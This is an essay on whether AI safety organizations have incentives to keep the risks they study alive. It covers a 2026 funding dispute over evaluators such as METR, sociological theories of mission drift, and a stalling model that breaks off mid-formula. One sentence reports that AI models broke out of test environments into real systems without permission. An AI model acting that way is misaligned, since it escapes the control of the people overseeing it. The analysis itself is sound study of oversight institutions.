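# Incentives for AI safety organizations to sustain the problems they address

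## The charge against AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations study, measure or try to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do, from its use in cyberattacks to people losing control of it. Some are part of companies that build AI, some belong to governments, and many are charities. They are funded because the harm is an unsolved problem, so critics ask whether their staff are under pressure to keep it looking unsolved.

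The suspicion is older than AI and is usually called the Shirky principle, after Clay Shirky, a New York University teacher who writes about the internet. He worded it this way: "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." According to the quotation history *Institutions will try to preserve the problem*, Shirky said this at the South by Southwest conference in Austin on 14 March 2010, and a colleague's tweet spread it the same day. The writer Kevin Kelly named the principle a few weeks later in *The Shirky Principle*, a short post on his blog, The Technium.

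The phrase, now used to make serious accusations, began as one line in a talk. It had no study behind it, and a reporter in the audience doubted that it was the talk's main point. Kelly also altered it. Shirky's "will try" suggests intention, whereas Kelly wrote that institutions often perpetuate their problem "inadvertently". Kelly's example was the trade union, in which nobody set out to keep the problem alive. Unions arose to protect workers from management, but as they grew they needed managers of their own. Companies felt they needed management to offset the unions, and each side ended up depending on the other.

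### The bodies concerned

The charge covers five kinds of organization. In-house safety teams, paid by AI developers, look for dangers in their employers' models and try to reduce them. Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use public money to test models and advise officials. Independent evaluators test developers' models or safety practices and report what they find, funded mostly by donations and grants and sometimes by fees. Research and advocacy nonprofits, also funded by donations and grants, produce studies or campaign for policies. Grant-makers decide which of the others get money, most of which comes from a few very rich people. Coefficient Giving, for instance, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ough noted in *Welcome to the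 AI doom wars* (2026) that both men are also investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

People and money move between these organizations. Transluce, an evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it took no money from AI companies in 2025 but got 38% of its revenue from gifts by people who work at two of them. Paul Christiano worked on OpenAI's safety team in 2017 and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and *A guide to the AI tribes*, by micheljusten, lists Christiano as head of safety at the American government institute. Still, wages, grants and public budgets create different incentives, and much of the argument in 2026 treated all five as one organization.

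### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

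Coxon expected to be accused of seeking publicity and insisted that the warning was no "marketing stunt". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and sceptics had long read the industry's talk of danger as a boast about its products. Critics made the accusation within days. Parker Thayer, a researcher whose posts Ough quotes, found that accounts belonging to people who expect AI to cause human extinction had amplified Coxon's thread in its first minutes, and that those people shared funders with the AI companies. Thayer called it the start of a "well-funded PR operation". Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, called it a "psy op". The theory behind both remarks is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On this theory, public fear leads to rules that make new models ruinously expensive to build, so the established companies never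 face real competition.

On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gave the critics much more material. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve so that safety work could keep up. The plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators "such as METR", a nonprofit that tests AI models, the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian governments to join. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably, and so did Musk, only days after the "psy op" remark.

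Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the most careful version of the sceptical case. Karpf granted, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that his company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to go public. Karpf then asked whether the industry should get to police itself. That question stands however sincere Amodei is, though most later criticism relied on doubting his sincerity.

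Two days after the essay, Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. Bass argues that Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into a foundation, Good Ventures, where it grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now makes up most of the portfolio. He says Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of safety groups, and that the same funders support METR, which would inspect Anthropic, and the Tarbell Center, which places journalism about AI risk in well-known outlets. He concludes that one pool of money pays for both the warnings about AI and the inspectors those warnings make necessary. In his words, "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem." On his account, the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, whatever the facts are.

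Bass's argument contains two opposing incentives. If METR's backers need Anthropic's shares to rise, METR has a reassurance incentive because it gains by reporting that risk is under control. If a journalism charity's grants depend on public fear, it has a problem-sustaining incentive because it could lose grants when the danger turns out to be small. Bass joins the two by supposing that fear sells Anthropic's models and will bring regulation that suits the company. That may be true, but Bass asserts the link without testing it, and fear can also put off customers and bring regulation that hurts the company. Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" also goes well beyond the figures, which concern a foundation's shareholding.

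The press and campaign groups soon took up the theme. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, brought it to Washington Examiner readers on 17 September. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, likened safety experts to the "counter-disinformation" researchers of the social media years in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). At the end of October, Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has supplied much of the AI safety field's funding and staff. Some criticism also came from outside the right. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said the AI industry itself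 had imposed the extinction story on everybody else.

Other critics accused the same bodies of being too soft. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to the company, too small and without any power that Anthropic could not revoke. In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a similar complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, pointing to its members' funders and to staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. Within three months, critics had accused evaluators both of inventing danger and of hiding it. Both charges cannot be true of a single report, but they might well be true of a single organization on different occasions.

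Each camp had events to cite. In November, an outside group said that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also proposed legislation based on five principles, one of which was embedded evaluators. Such a law would guarantee evaluators a market and make it harder for a company to remove them.

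### The replies

The fullest reply to the sceptics came in mid-October from Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander first points out that people with no company to promote are just as worried, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and a majority of the academics in one large survey. Second, Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and without a job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that rival organizations would have to cooperate on safety, which is recognizably the same plan as in 2026. Finally, some people risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

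This is good evidence that the people concerned believe what they say. Anyone who gave the warning before there was money in it did not invent it for money, and few people give up a fortune for a story they know to be false. But Alexander is answering a charge against companies, while the Shirky principle applies to institutions in general, which can sustain the problems they address even when everyone in them is sincere. The sacrifice shows what Kokotajlo believed in 2024. Kokotajlo then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and it has a payroll and donors like any other.

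Alexander and Bak-Coleman use the career of Page Hedley, a lawyer, to support opposing sides. In 2017 Amodei hired Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Alexander takes this as proof that Amodei was sincerely worried long before Anthropic existed. Hedley went on to direct AI grants at a philanthropic fund and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman treats this career as an example of the revolving door. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't establish whether Guidelight's evaluations are any good.

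Tyler Johnston instead asked who was paying the critics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) draws on more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, which he collected using keyword searches and AI tools and sorted into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. Posts making each of the nine attacks jumped right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with industry backing. Johnston acknowledges that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism for it, and he found no industry ties for some of the loudest critics. The method is weak because a search for accounts that push a narrative will find accounts that push it, and a huge news story can cause a jump in posts without any coordination.

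A later Model Republic report, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, strengthened the case. It identified over 80 influencers who had probably taken money, mostly without disclosing it, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Both sides had plenty of political money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and others, but by October 2026 pro-safety funds had become a major force in the midterm elections, as Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

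Johnston's finding has the same limits as the charge it answers, because Bass's funding does not show that Bass is wrong about METR, just as METR's funding does not show that METR is wrong about Anthropic. Even Alexander makes this mistake when he remarks in an aside that Yann LeCun, the third of AI's celebrated founders, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

### Three claims in one

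Most of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once one pulls apart three claims that both sides tend to make in a single breath:

- Safety organizations have an incentive to keep the problem alive.
- The incentive changes what they do or report.
- The risk is therefore smaller than they say.

Accounts, contracts and donor lists can show that the incentive exists. Showing that it changes behaviour requires comparing what organizations with different incentives report about the same thing, or what one organization did before and after its incentives changed. The size of the risk has to be judged from evidence about AI systems. Almost all the evidence Thayer, Bass and Crozier offer is about whether the incentive exists.

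Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it comes from. A source's incentives can make its claim weaker evidence, but they don't necessarily make it worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A neutral evaluator flags 18 of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 8 of the 80 safe ones, so 69% of the models it flags are dangerous. An evaluator that gains from raising alarms flags all 20 dangerous models and 48 of the safe ones, so only 29% of the models it flags are dangerous, which is still higher than the 20% among all new models.

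A reader who took the second evaluator's reports at face value would greatly overestimate the danger, so the critics are partly right. But correcting for this requires knowing that the evaluator does raise false alarms and roughly how often, and the fact that it profits from them isn't enough to estimate the rate. If an evaluator reported danger every time, the reader's estimate would stay at 20%, the same as with no evaluator. This kind of bias weakens the evidence of danger without providing any evidence of safety. It even makes some reports more valuable, because the 32 models that the alarm-prone evaluator passes are all safe, whereas the neutral one passes two dangerous models.

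Motive matters mostly because outsiders often cannot check a finding themselves. A customer can look under the sink to check a plumber's report of a leak, even though the plumber stands to gain from the repair. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It instead gives evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and conclusions. The public then has to take a good part of the result on trust, so it has good reason to ask who pays the evaluators and what they hope to gain later. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on conflicts of interest overlooks pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such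 questions matter far less when a finding comes with data and code that a rival can rerun.

### Exaggeration, selection and drift

Critics such as Wang and Thayer assume that if safety organizations lean towards alarm, somebody planned it. To prove deliberate exaggeration, they would need documents or testimony showing that people say things in public that they do not believe in private. Thayer's evidence was that like-minded accounts reposted Coxon quickly and had funders in common, which one would also see among friends who share a sincere fear.

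Selection produces the same bias without dishonesty. People who think the danger is slight rarely apply for jobs reducing it, and grant-makers worried about extinction rarely fund people who aren't. The biographies Alexander cites in the field's defence fit this pattern fairly well, because the people in them were worried first and built their careers and organizations out of that worry. Selection can also lower the level of alarm, as it presumably did a little among the remaining staff at Anthropic when Coxon quit.

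Drift is subtler, and it is what Kelly had in mind. A research group makes hundreds of small decisions about which test to run next, where to set the threshold for concern, and whether a dull negative result is worth writing up. If the more alarming choice is slightly better for next year's budget each time, these decisions can add up to a large distortion that no one intended. Techdirt's *Institutions Will Seek To Preserve The Problem* paired the Shirky principle with Upton Sinclair's remark that a man finds it hard to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Defenders have mostly offered proof that the organizations are sincere, which rules out lying but not selection or drift.

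A funder, legislator or anyone else who has to judge the charge in a real case would do well to start with the mechanisms by which organizations lose sight of their goals, which researchers have studied a good deal. They can then consider what the particular organization would lose if the problem shrank, and what it would gain by calling the problem solved. Precedents from public health and government show how organizations in that position have behaved when their problem did shrink. The next step is to check the organization's own findings for bias towards either alarm or reassurance. Remedies belong at the end because the right one depends on the cause, and a rule that detects lying won't stop an organization from drifting away from its goals unintentionally.

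## How organizations lose sight of their goals and survive failure

Sociologists have studied this kind of drift for more than a century, mostly in political parties, government offices and charities. In what they call goal displacement, an organization's stated goal gives way to another, often its own survival or procedures, while the mission statement usually stays the same. In goal succession, an organization openly adopts a new goal after reaching or abandoning its old one. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, did this when it turned to birth defects after a vaccine arrived. Nonprofit researchers make much the same distinction. According to Michael Meyer's review *Breaking Good?* (2025), they treat "mission drift" as a cardinal sin and "mission shift" as a legitimate response to a changing environment.

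The distinction matters for accountability. If a group announces that it will stop testing whether chatbots help people make weapons and will study AI's effect on jobs instead, its donors can decide whether to pay for that. Under displacement, donors don't get that choice, because nobody tells them the goal has changed. An openly announced goal isn't necessarily a good one, though. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, point out that birth defects were a much broader problem than polio and presumably harder to solve.

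### Rules and measures that take the goal's place

In an essay first published in 1940 and included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Robert Merton traced goal displacement to the discipline that makes an office efficient. An office trains its staff to follow rules so that they act reliably. It instils more devotion to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load. Over time, the staff come to obey the rules for their own sake rather than to achieve something. The office then fails when a case arises that the people who wrote the rules never imagined, because its staff keep following them.

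Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. He then sailed with the expedition, on a ship flying the American flag, to a base in Antarctic territory that Americans had explored and occupied. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had been out of the country, explaining that it could not treat the base as American soil without trespassing on international questions.

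Nobody at the bureau stood to gain by turning Balchen away, so the case differs from the accusation against AI safety organizations. Merton thought careers played a part, since pensions and promotion by seniority give officials reason to be cautious. He also described officials uniting against a new political chief, either by withholding information or by sending the newcomer too many documents to absorb. But he thought vested interests explained only part, perhaps the smaller part, of officials' resistance to change. He attributed the rest to pride of craft, which he found even among pickpockets, who take extra risks for the prestige of emptying a left front trouser pocket.

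An evaluator with Merton's problem would keep running the same tests on every new model because they are standard, long after they had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. An in-house safety team with the same problem would treat a model as safe once the paperwork was complete. Both failures would make AI look safer than it is. A sign of either is that staff defend an outdated procedure by citing the procedure itself. However, there can be good reasons for rigid rules. Repeating a test allows comparison between models, and if a safety team waives its rules in special cases, every product launch will be treated as one.

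Merton wrote about officials who expected to keep their posts for life. AI safety researchers often change employers, and a test that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's. As a result, few procedures last long enough for staff to value them for their own sake. The theory fits government institutes better than small charities because the institutes have civil service careers and legal procedures.

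Warner and Havens's *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (1968) argues that rules displace goals most easily when the goals are so general that nobody can say how near they are. A charity that vaccinates children can count the children, but one that wants advanced AI to "go well" cannot count the catastrophes that failed to happen. Its managers and donors still need some way to judge the work, so they count what they can, such as papers, workshops, new staff and money raised. Management writers tell nonprofits that "what you measure is what you get", to which organizational researchers, as Meyer notes, answer that "you only get what you measure". People who produce what is counted get promoted and funded, so more of the work goes into producing it, and eventually the organization is very good at activities whose connection with the goal nobody has checked.

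Of all the theories here, this one probably fits AI safety best. It also allows comparisons within the field, since an organization that sets out to build a reliable test for one dangerous ability should drift from its goal less than one that sets out to protect humanity's future. After such a drift, one would expect an organization to fill its annual report with publications and meetings and leave out whether any risk rose or fell. But one would expect the same from an honest organization working on a problem that nobody yet knows how to measure. An intangible goal also doesn't favour alarm in particular, because an organization whose progress nobody can measure can announce a success as easily as a crisis.

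### People who need the organization to last

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, was active in his country's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. In 1911 he published a study of how such parties changed as they grew, and long extracts from it appear in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970). At first, delegates keep their ordinary jobs and work for the movement in their spare time. As the party grows, the work gets harder, so the party hires full-time officials. These officials learn things about law, finance and parliamentary procedure that ordinary members don't know, which makes them hard to replace. They also come to depend on their salary, and Tolbert and Hiatt quote Michels's remark that losing the position "would be a financial disaster". The officials therefore become wary of anything that might get the party banned or broken up, including the revolution it exists to bring about.

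Michels gave figures to show how attractive these jobs were. Of 141 students he counted at the party's training school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found work in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Those who went back tended to resent it. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts Michels's argument that the party offered its officials social mobility and relative affluence, and sees "at least a tendency" for officials to take over large parties. Michels also noticed that leaders took advantage of being indispensable. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned their seats in a dispute with party members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

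Michels called the result an iron law, which was too strong. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a well-known exception, the International Typographical Union. This American printers' union had two lasting factions and often voted its leaders out. Its officials earned little more than the members did, so losing office did them little harm. Members could also bypass the leaders and force a vote on an issue. Because they worked odd hours, they socialized with each other and often talked about union politics.

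An interest in survival can make an organization timid. Michels saw this in party officials, and wrote that organization gives even the most revolutionary party "an indelible stamp of conservatism". By the same logic, a campaign group with a large payroll would drop demands that lose it invitations from ministers, and an evaluator would soften a report that might lose it access to the next model. An interest in survival leads a group to exaggerate danger only if alarm keeps that particular group alive, a condition that people who accuse AI safety groups of exaggeration sometimes leave out. The condition is plausible for a charity whose small donors give when they are frightened, and much less so for an evaluator that depends on the cooperation of AI companies.

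Michels's argument also assumes that officials have nowhere else to go. A technical researcher who leaves a safety nonprofit can often find better-paid work at an AI company, so losing one job is hardly a disaster. But people may depend on the field rather than on a particular employer. Someone who has spent ten years on AI catastrophe has expertise that would lose much of its value if the danger proved small, whoever their employer is. This is probably truer of policy specialists than of engineers, whose skills are useful in other fields.

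Michels assumed throughout that the organization was still strong. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Meyer and Zucker asked why some organizations perform badly year after year and still don't close. They thought such organizations were common, although economists had long expected competition to replace inefficient organizations with efficient ones. They explained this by separating performance from persistence, which others had treated as one thing. How well an organization does its job depends a great deal on management, but whether it goes on existing depends on what owners, managers, workers and the public want from it, and these people often want different things.

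Owners gain little from a company that loses money, but its workers still have jobs, its suppliers still have a customer, and its town still has the wages that workers spend in local shops. These dependents benefit as long as the organization exists, even if it performs badly. While it prospers, nobody notices this difference in interests, because profits and jobs arrive together. When performance falls, the owners start to think about selling or closing, which gives the dependents a reason to organize. Bad results can even give the dependents more influence, because the owners fight less hard for a stake that is worth less, while the dependents stand to lose as much as ever. If the dependents are strong enough to prevent closure but also block the painful changes that might restore performance, the organization can keep performing badly for a long time.

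The Rath Packing Company, a meatpacker in Waterloo, Iowa, went through much of this sequence. Rath had once run one of the largest meatpacking plants in the United States, but by the late 1970s it was losing money, and its shareholders had little left to protect, while its workers and the city had a great deal. In 1980 the workers gave up part of their pay to become majority owners, and public money helped keep the company going. They could gain control on these terms only because Rath was losing money; the owners of a profitable company would not have accepted them. The workers kept the plant open for some years but could not make it profitable. Rath filed for bankruptcy in 1983 and closed in 1985.

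A meatpacker has to pay for its pigs, which limits how long it can be kept alive while failing, but a nonprofit can continue for as long as a loyal donor funds it. A nonprofit also has no owners, so the pressure for results has to come mainly from its donors and board. The people who depend on it include its staff, the students whose fellowships it pays for, officials who rely on its reports, and perhaps an AI company that cites it as an outside evaluator. If such an organization were permanently failing, its defenders would probably answer questions about results by pointing to the talent and community that closing it would destroy. They might be right about the talent, because a country that broke up its only team of AI testers could regret it in the next emergency.

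The theory of permanently failing organizations doesn't require anyone to exaggerate, since an evaluator could report every finding honestly and still be useless. *Archetypes of Organizational Success and Failure* (Fleck, 2009) summarizes permanent failure as continued existence combined with persistently poor performance. Persistently poor performance takes years to establish, so the theory can't yet be used to conclude much about organizations only a few years old. The paper compares General Electric with its declining rival Westinghouse and counts a company's ability to outlive its members as success. That makes sense for a business, but critics worry about the same ability in an organization set up to finish a task.

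Bad work can also persist without anybody defending it. *A Basic Theory of Inheritance* (Vermeulen, 2018) argues that a harmful practice can survive in an industry if people associate it with success, cannot tell what its real effects are, and adopt it faster than it kills the organizations that use it. In one of its examples, British fertility clinics raise their success rates at once by turning away difficult cases, but they never gain the experience of treating those cases, and the harm appears only later. AI testing seems vulnerable to the same problem. Others may copy a method because a respected laboratory published it, and nobody may find out for years whether it works, because the disasters it should predict are rare or have not happened.

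### Allies and funders with other aims

Outsiders can also change an organization's goals. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. The Authority had powerful opponents and needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. These partners gained a say in policy. The Authority had planned to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, but it gave up the plan after its own agricultural staff sided with the colleges against it. It also came into conflict with federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers and conserve soil.

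Selznick called this cooptation: bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions to avert a threat. The organization gains support and survives, but its new allies want something in return, and staff who hold to the original aim become isolated. Tolbert and Hiatt describe leaders coopting rebels within an organization by giving them a place in the inner circle.

In AI safety, the most valuable thing an ally can offer is access. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could revoke whatever power METR had is essentially a worry about cooptation, and a similar worry applies to an AI company that hires its critics. Pressure from a developer runs towards reassurance, while pressure from a donor or campaign with strong views about extinction runs towards alarm, so anyone using Selznick has to identify the allies before predicting anything. A policy change that suits a partner and comes soon after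 that partner gains influence would be evidence of cooptation. The timing alone proves little, because closer contact with a developer may have taught the evaluator something true, such as that a test it had relied on was broken.

Meyer and Zucker's account doesn't explain why funders keep paying for a nonprofit that fails. In *Successful Failure*, Seibel (1996) concluded that the funders must have an interest in the failure and in not knowing about it. He studied help for battered women and employment for disabled people, and argued that in both cases the funders didn't necessarily want good performance and were content with a symbolic solution.

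For example, a city that pays for a women's refuge can show that it takes domestic violence seriously, while reducing the violence would take years of expensive changes to policing and housing and would offend people. A government that pays for special workshops can say that disabled people have work without forcing ordinary employers to hire them. A careful study of results would only embarrass the funder, so the funder may not ask for one. None of this requires anyone to be cynical. Seibel thought that this arrangement had little room to develop in competitive markets and democratic government, and that nonprofits offered much better conditions for it.

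Seibel had already called German nonprofits "problem nonsolvers" in the subtitle of *The Function of Mellow Weakness* (Seibel, 1989). In a later chapter, also called *Successful Failure* (Seibel, 2022), he added that board members may care more about reputation, power and contacts than about how well the organization performs. He also thought such organizations could be useful, because a society may need somebody to address unsolvable problems so that the failure doesn't discredit its central institutions. Meyer reports that economists criticized Seibel's thesis immediately and that few scholars outside the German-speaking countries took it up.

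Applied to AI, Seibel's theory suggests that some funders want reassurance more than results. A government might found a testing institute because that is cheaper and less controversial than regulating anybody. An AI company might pay for safety research and never ask whether the research changed a product. Renewing grants without asking about results would be a sign of this, although a funder may also skip the review because the grant is small or the work has barely begun. The theory fits some of the field's largest donors poorly, because people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, including them, gain very little from a symbolic solution. The evidence of sincerity that Alexander collected therefore weakens the case for this particular mechanism.

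### Claiming success and crisis together

The American sociologist Howard Becker made the observation closest to the accusation against AI safety groups. In *Outsiders* (1963), which includes a study of the US narcotics bureau's campaign against marijuana, he wrote that people who enforce rules have to justify their jobs. They must show that the problem still exists, since otherwise nobody would need them, but also that they are good at dealing with it. When they ask for money, they therefore tend to make two claims at once. *Becker: Moral Entrepreneurs*, a set of course notes on the book, describes these as claims that the problem is nearing solution and that it is worse than ever. In *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders*, Becker made the general point more mildly, writing that the people in criminal justice organizations, like all professional groups, had their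 own interests and perspectives.

Enforcers can also help to produce the offences they are fighting. The sociologist Gary Marx distinguished three ways they do this: escalating a conflict, declining to enforce a rule, and covertly making an offence easier to commit. AI evaluators do something that at least resembles the third when they build a scenario to elicit misbehaviour from a model and then report the misbehaviour. They usually have a sound reason, since it is better to find the behaviour in a test than in a hospital or a bank. But readers need to know how strongly the test encouraged it.

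Becker's mechanism is the only one here that leads directly to exaggerated danger. It predicts that safety organizations will announce breakthroughs and a worsening crisis in the same appeal, and that they will use every result, good or bad, to argue for a larger budget. But with AI, both claims can easily be true. A safety team may get better at catching deceptive models while the models become more capable of deception, just as police may arrest more burglars in a year when burglary rises. Making both claims is much more suspicious when the problem is stable, or when the organization supports both with the same figure, for instance by citing a rise in detected incidents as proof of both its skill and growing danger.

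### How much the cases can prove

Nearly all these theories rest on a handful of cases that the theorists chose because they fit. Michels knew one party from the inside and drew on others for support. Merton's best-known illustration is a single immigration ruling, Selznick studied one agency, Seibel used two examples, and Meyer and Zucker built their book around four. Such case studies can show that a mechanism exists and how it operates, but not how often it affects a given kind of organization, because nobody counted the organizations that resisted it. Organizations that did their job and closed are also harder to study because they have no staff left to interview, and researchers seldom write about offices that applied their rules sensibly. The printers' union is more useful than most cases because researchers chose it as an exception and asked what was different about it. Even so, Tolbert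 and Hiatt concede that one cannot tell which of its unusual features made it an exception.

Larger studies of nonprofits in general have mixed results. Meyer describes a survey of 521 Swiss nonprofits in which those that managed themselves strategically reported less mission drift, despite decades of warnings that professional managers would draw charities away from their missions. Nonprofits under coercive outside pressure reported more drift, roughly as Selznick would have expected. But the survey used a convenience sample, and organizations with a clear mission may find it easier to plan. Another study followed 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 to 2015. Those with a strategic plan were less likely to become insolvent, but they also responded less to the needs of their communities. This modestly supports Meyer and Zucker's central idea, since the same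 practice was linked to both survival and lower responsiveness.

The differences between AI safety and these settings mostly weaken the theories, but they also make them harder to test. Many AI safety organizations are young, and goal displacement takes time. If a three-year-old group leans towards alarm, this is more likely because worried people founded it than because its goals have been displaced. The technology also changes so fast that a group may have to revise its aims every year or two to stay relevant. Outsiders may then struggle to tell a legitimate change from a self-serving one, because the group can always cite a new model to justify either.

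An organization may also be struggling because its problem is hard. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that nongovernmental organizations underperform more often because their management systems are poorly suited to complex problems than because their missions are unworthy. The table below therefore lists an innocent explanation beside each trace. Finding a trace is a reason to look further, but it is evidence of displacement only to the extent that an investigator can show the innocent explanation is unlikely.

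| Mechanism | Visible trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials protect the organization that employs them | Demands soften as the payroll grows, and the same leaders stay for many years | Experience has made the leaders more realistic, and supporters trust them |
| Rules become ends | Staff defend an outdated test by citing the procedure | Repeating the test keeps results comparable over time |
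| Countable work replaces an intangible goal | Reports list papers, events and staff, with nothing on whether the risk changed | Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk |
| Allies bend the goal | Policy changes soon after a partner gains influence, and in the partner's favour | The partner supplied information that changed people's minds |
| Dependents keep a failing organization alive | Defenders answer questions about results by pointing to jobs, talent and community | The work is slow, and the expertise would be hard to rebuild |
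| Funders prefer a symbolic solution | Grants come up for renewal and nobody asks for results | The grant is too small or too recent to justify a review |
| Staff claim success and crisis together | Good and bad results alike support a larger budget | The organization is improving while the problem grows |
| People copy a bad practice | Many organizations use a method that nobody has validated | The method is the best one available so far |

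## Working out what an organization gains if the problem persists

Signs of drift like those in the table take years to appear, but outsiders can work out an organization's incentives on the day it opens. They first list who pays it, how much each payer gives and what each expects in return. They then ask what would happen to its budget, jobs and standing if somebody solved the problem, if the problem grew, if it turned out to have been small all along, or if nobody managed to measure it.

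An organization's funding stops if its problem is solved or turns out to have been small all along, but the two outcomes affect reputations very differently. The head of a charity that helped to solve a problem can get credit for it for decades, while someone whose charity spent ten years on a false alarm has to justify that work. An organization may therefore work hard to solve its problem and still resist evidence that the problem was never large.

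The answers also vary within an organization, so the table below has separate rows for leaders, staff and funders. It covers an invented charity that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. The charity's founder runs it, most of its staff are engineers, and most of its $10 million a year comes from a foundation that also pays for malaria treatment.

| | Somebody solves the problem | The problem grows | It was small all along | Nobody can measure it |
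|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Loses the job eventually, with a success to show for it | Gets a bigger budget and more invitations | Loses the job and a reputation for good judgement | Keeps the job, but has to argue for every renewal |
| Engineers | Take better-paid jobs elsewhere | Get more colleagues and more work | Take better-paid jobs elsewhere | Keep the work, without knowing if it helps |
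| Foundation | Claims a success and treats more malaria | Pays more | Suffers some embarrassment and treats more malaria | Goes on paying without knowing what it buys |

Only the director would be badly hurt if the danger proved small. The engineers and the foundation would manage well without it, so it is inaccurate to say that "the organization" needs the danger. The last column describes much of AI safety today, because, as Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, some of the harms the field worries about may appear only in the future. For a charity in that position, a rival with a cheap, decisive test could be a bigger threat than good news about AI.

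Much of the information needed to assess a real organization is public. American charities' tax returns list their officers' pay, several large foundations publish their grants, and job advertisements show roughly what the staff could earn elsewhere.

### A model of stalling

A little algebra shows when these gains and losses would make stalling worthwhile. Suppose an organization's people enjoy a surplus *b* each year the problem stays open. The surplus is whatever they get beyond what they would have without the organization, such as status or higher pay than in their next-best job. Working hard on the problem costs them *c* a year and solves it by the end of the year with probability λ. Solving it is worth *S* to them. While the problem stays open, their funding ends with probability *q* a year for some other reason. They value a dollar next year at δ dollars today.

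If they coast, they collect *b* this year and, with probability 1 − *q*, are in the same position next year. The value of coasting is therefore *V* = *b* + δ(1 − *q*)*V*, which gives

*V* = *b* / (1 − δ(1 − *q*)).

A year of effort makes a difference only if it succeeds. They then receive *S* at the end of the year and give up (1 − *q*)*V*, which is what they could have expected from carrying on. The effort is worth its cost if δλ(*S* − (1 − *q*)*V*) > *c*, or

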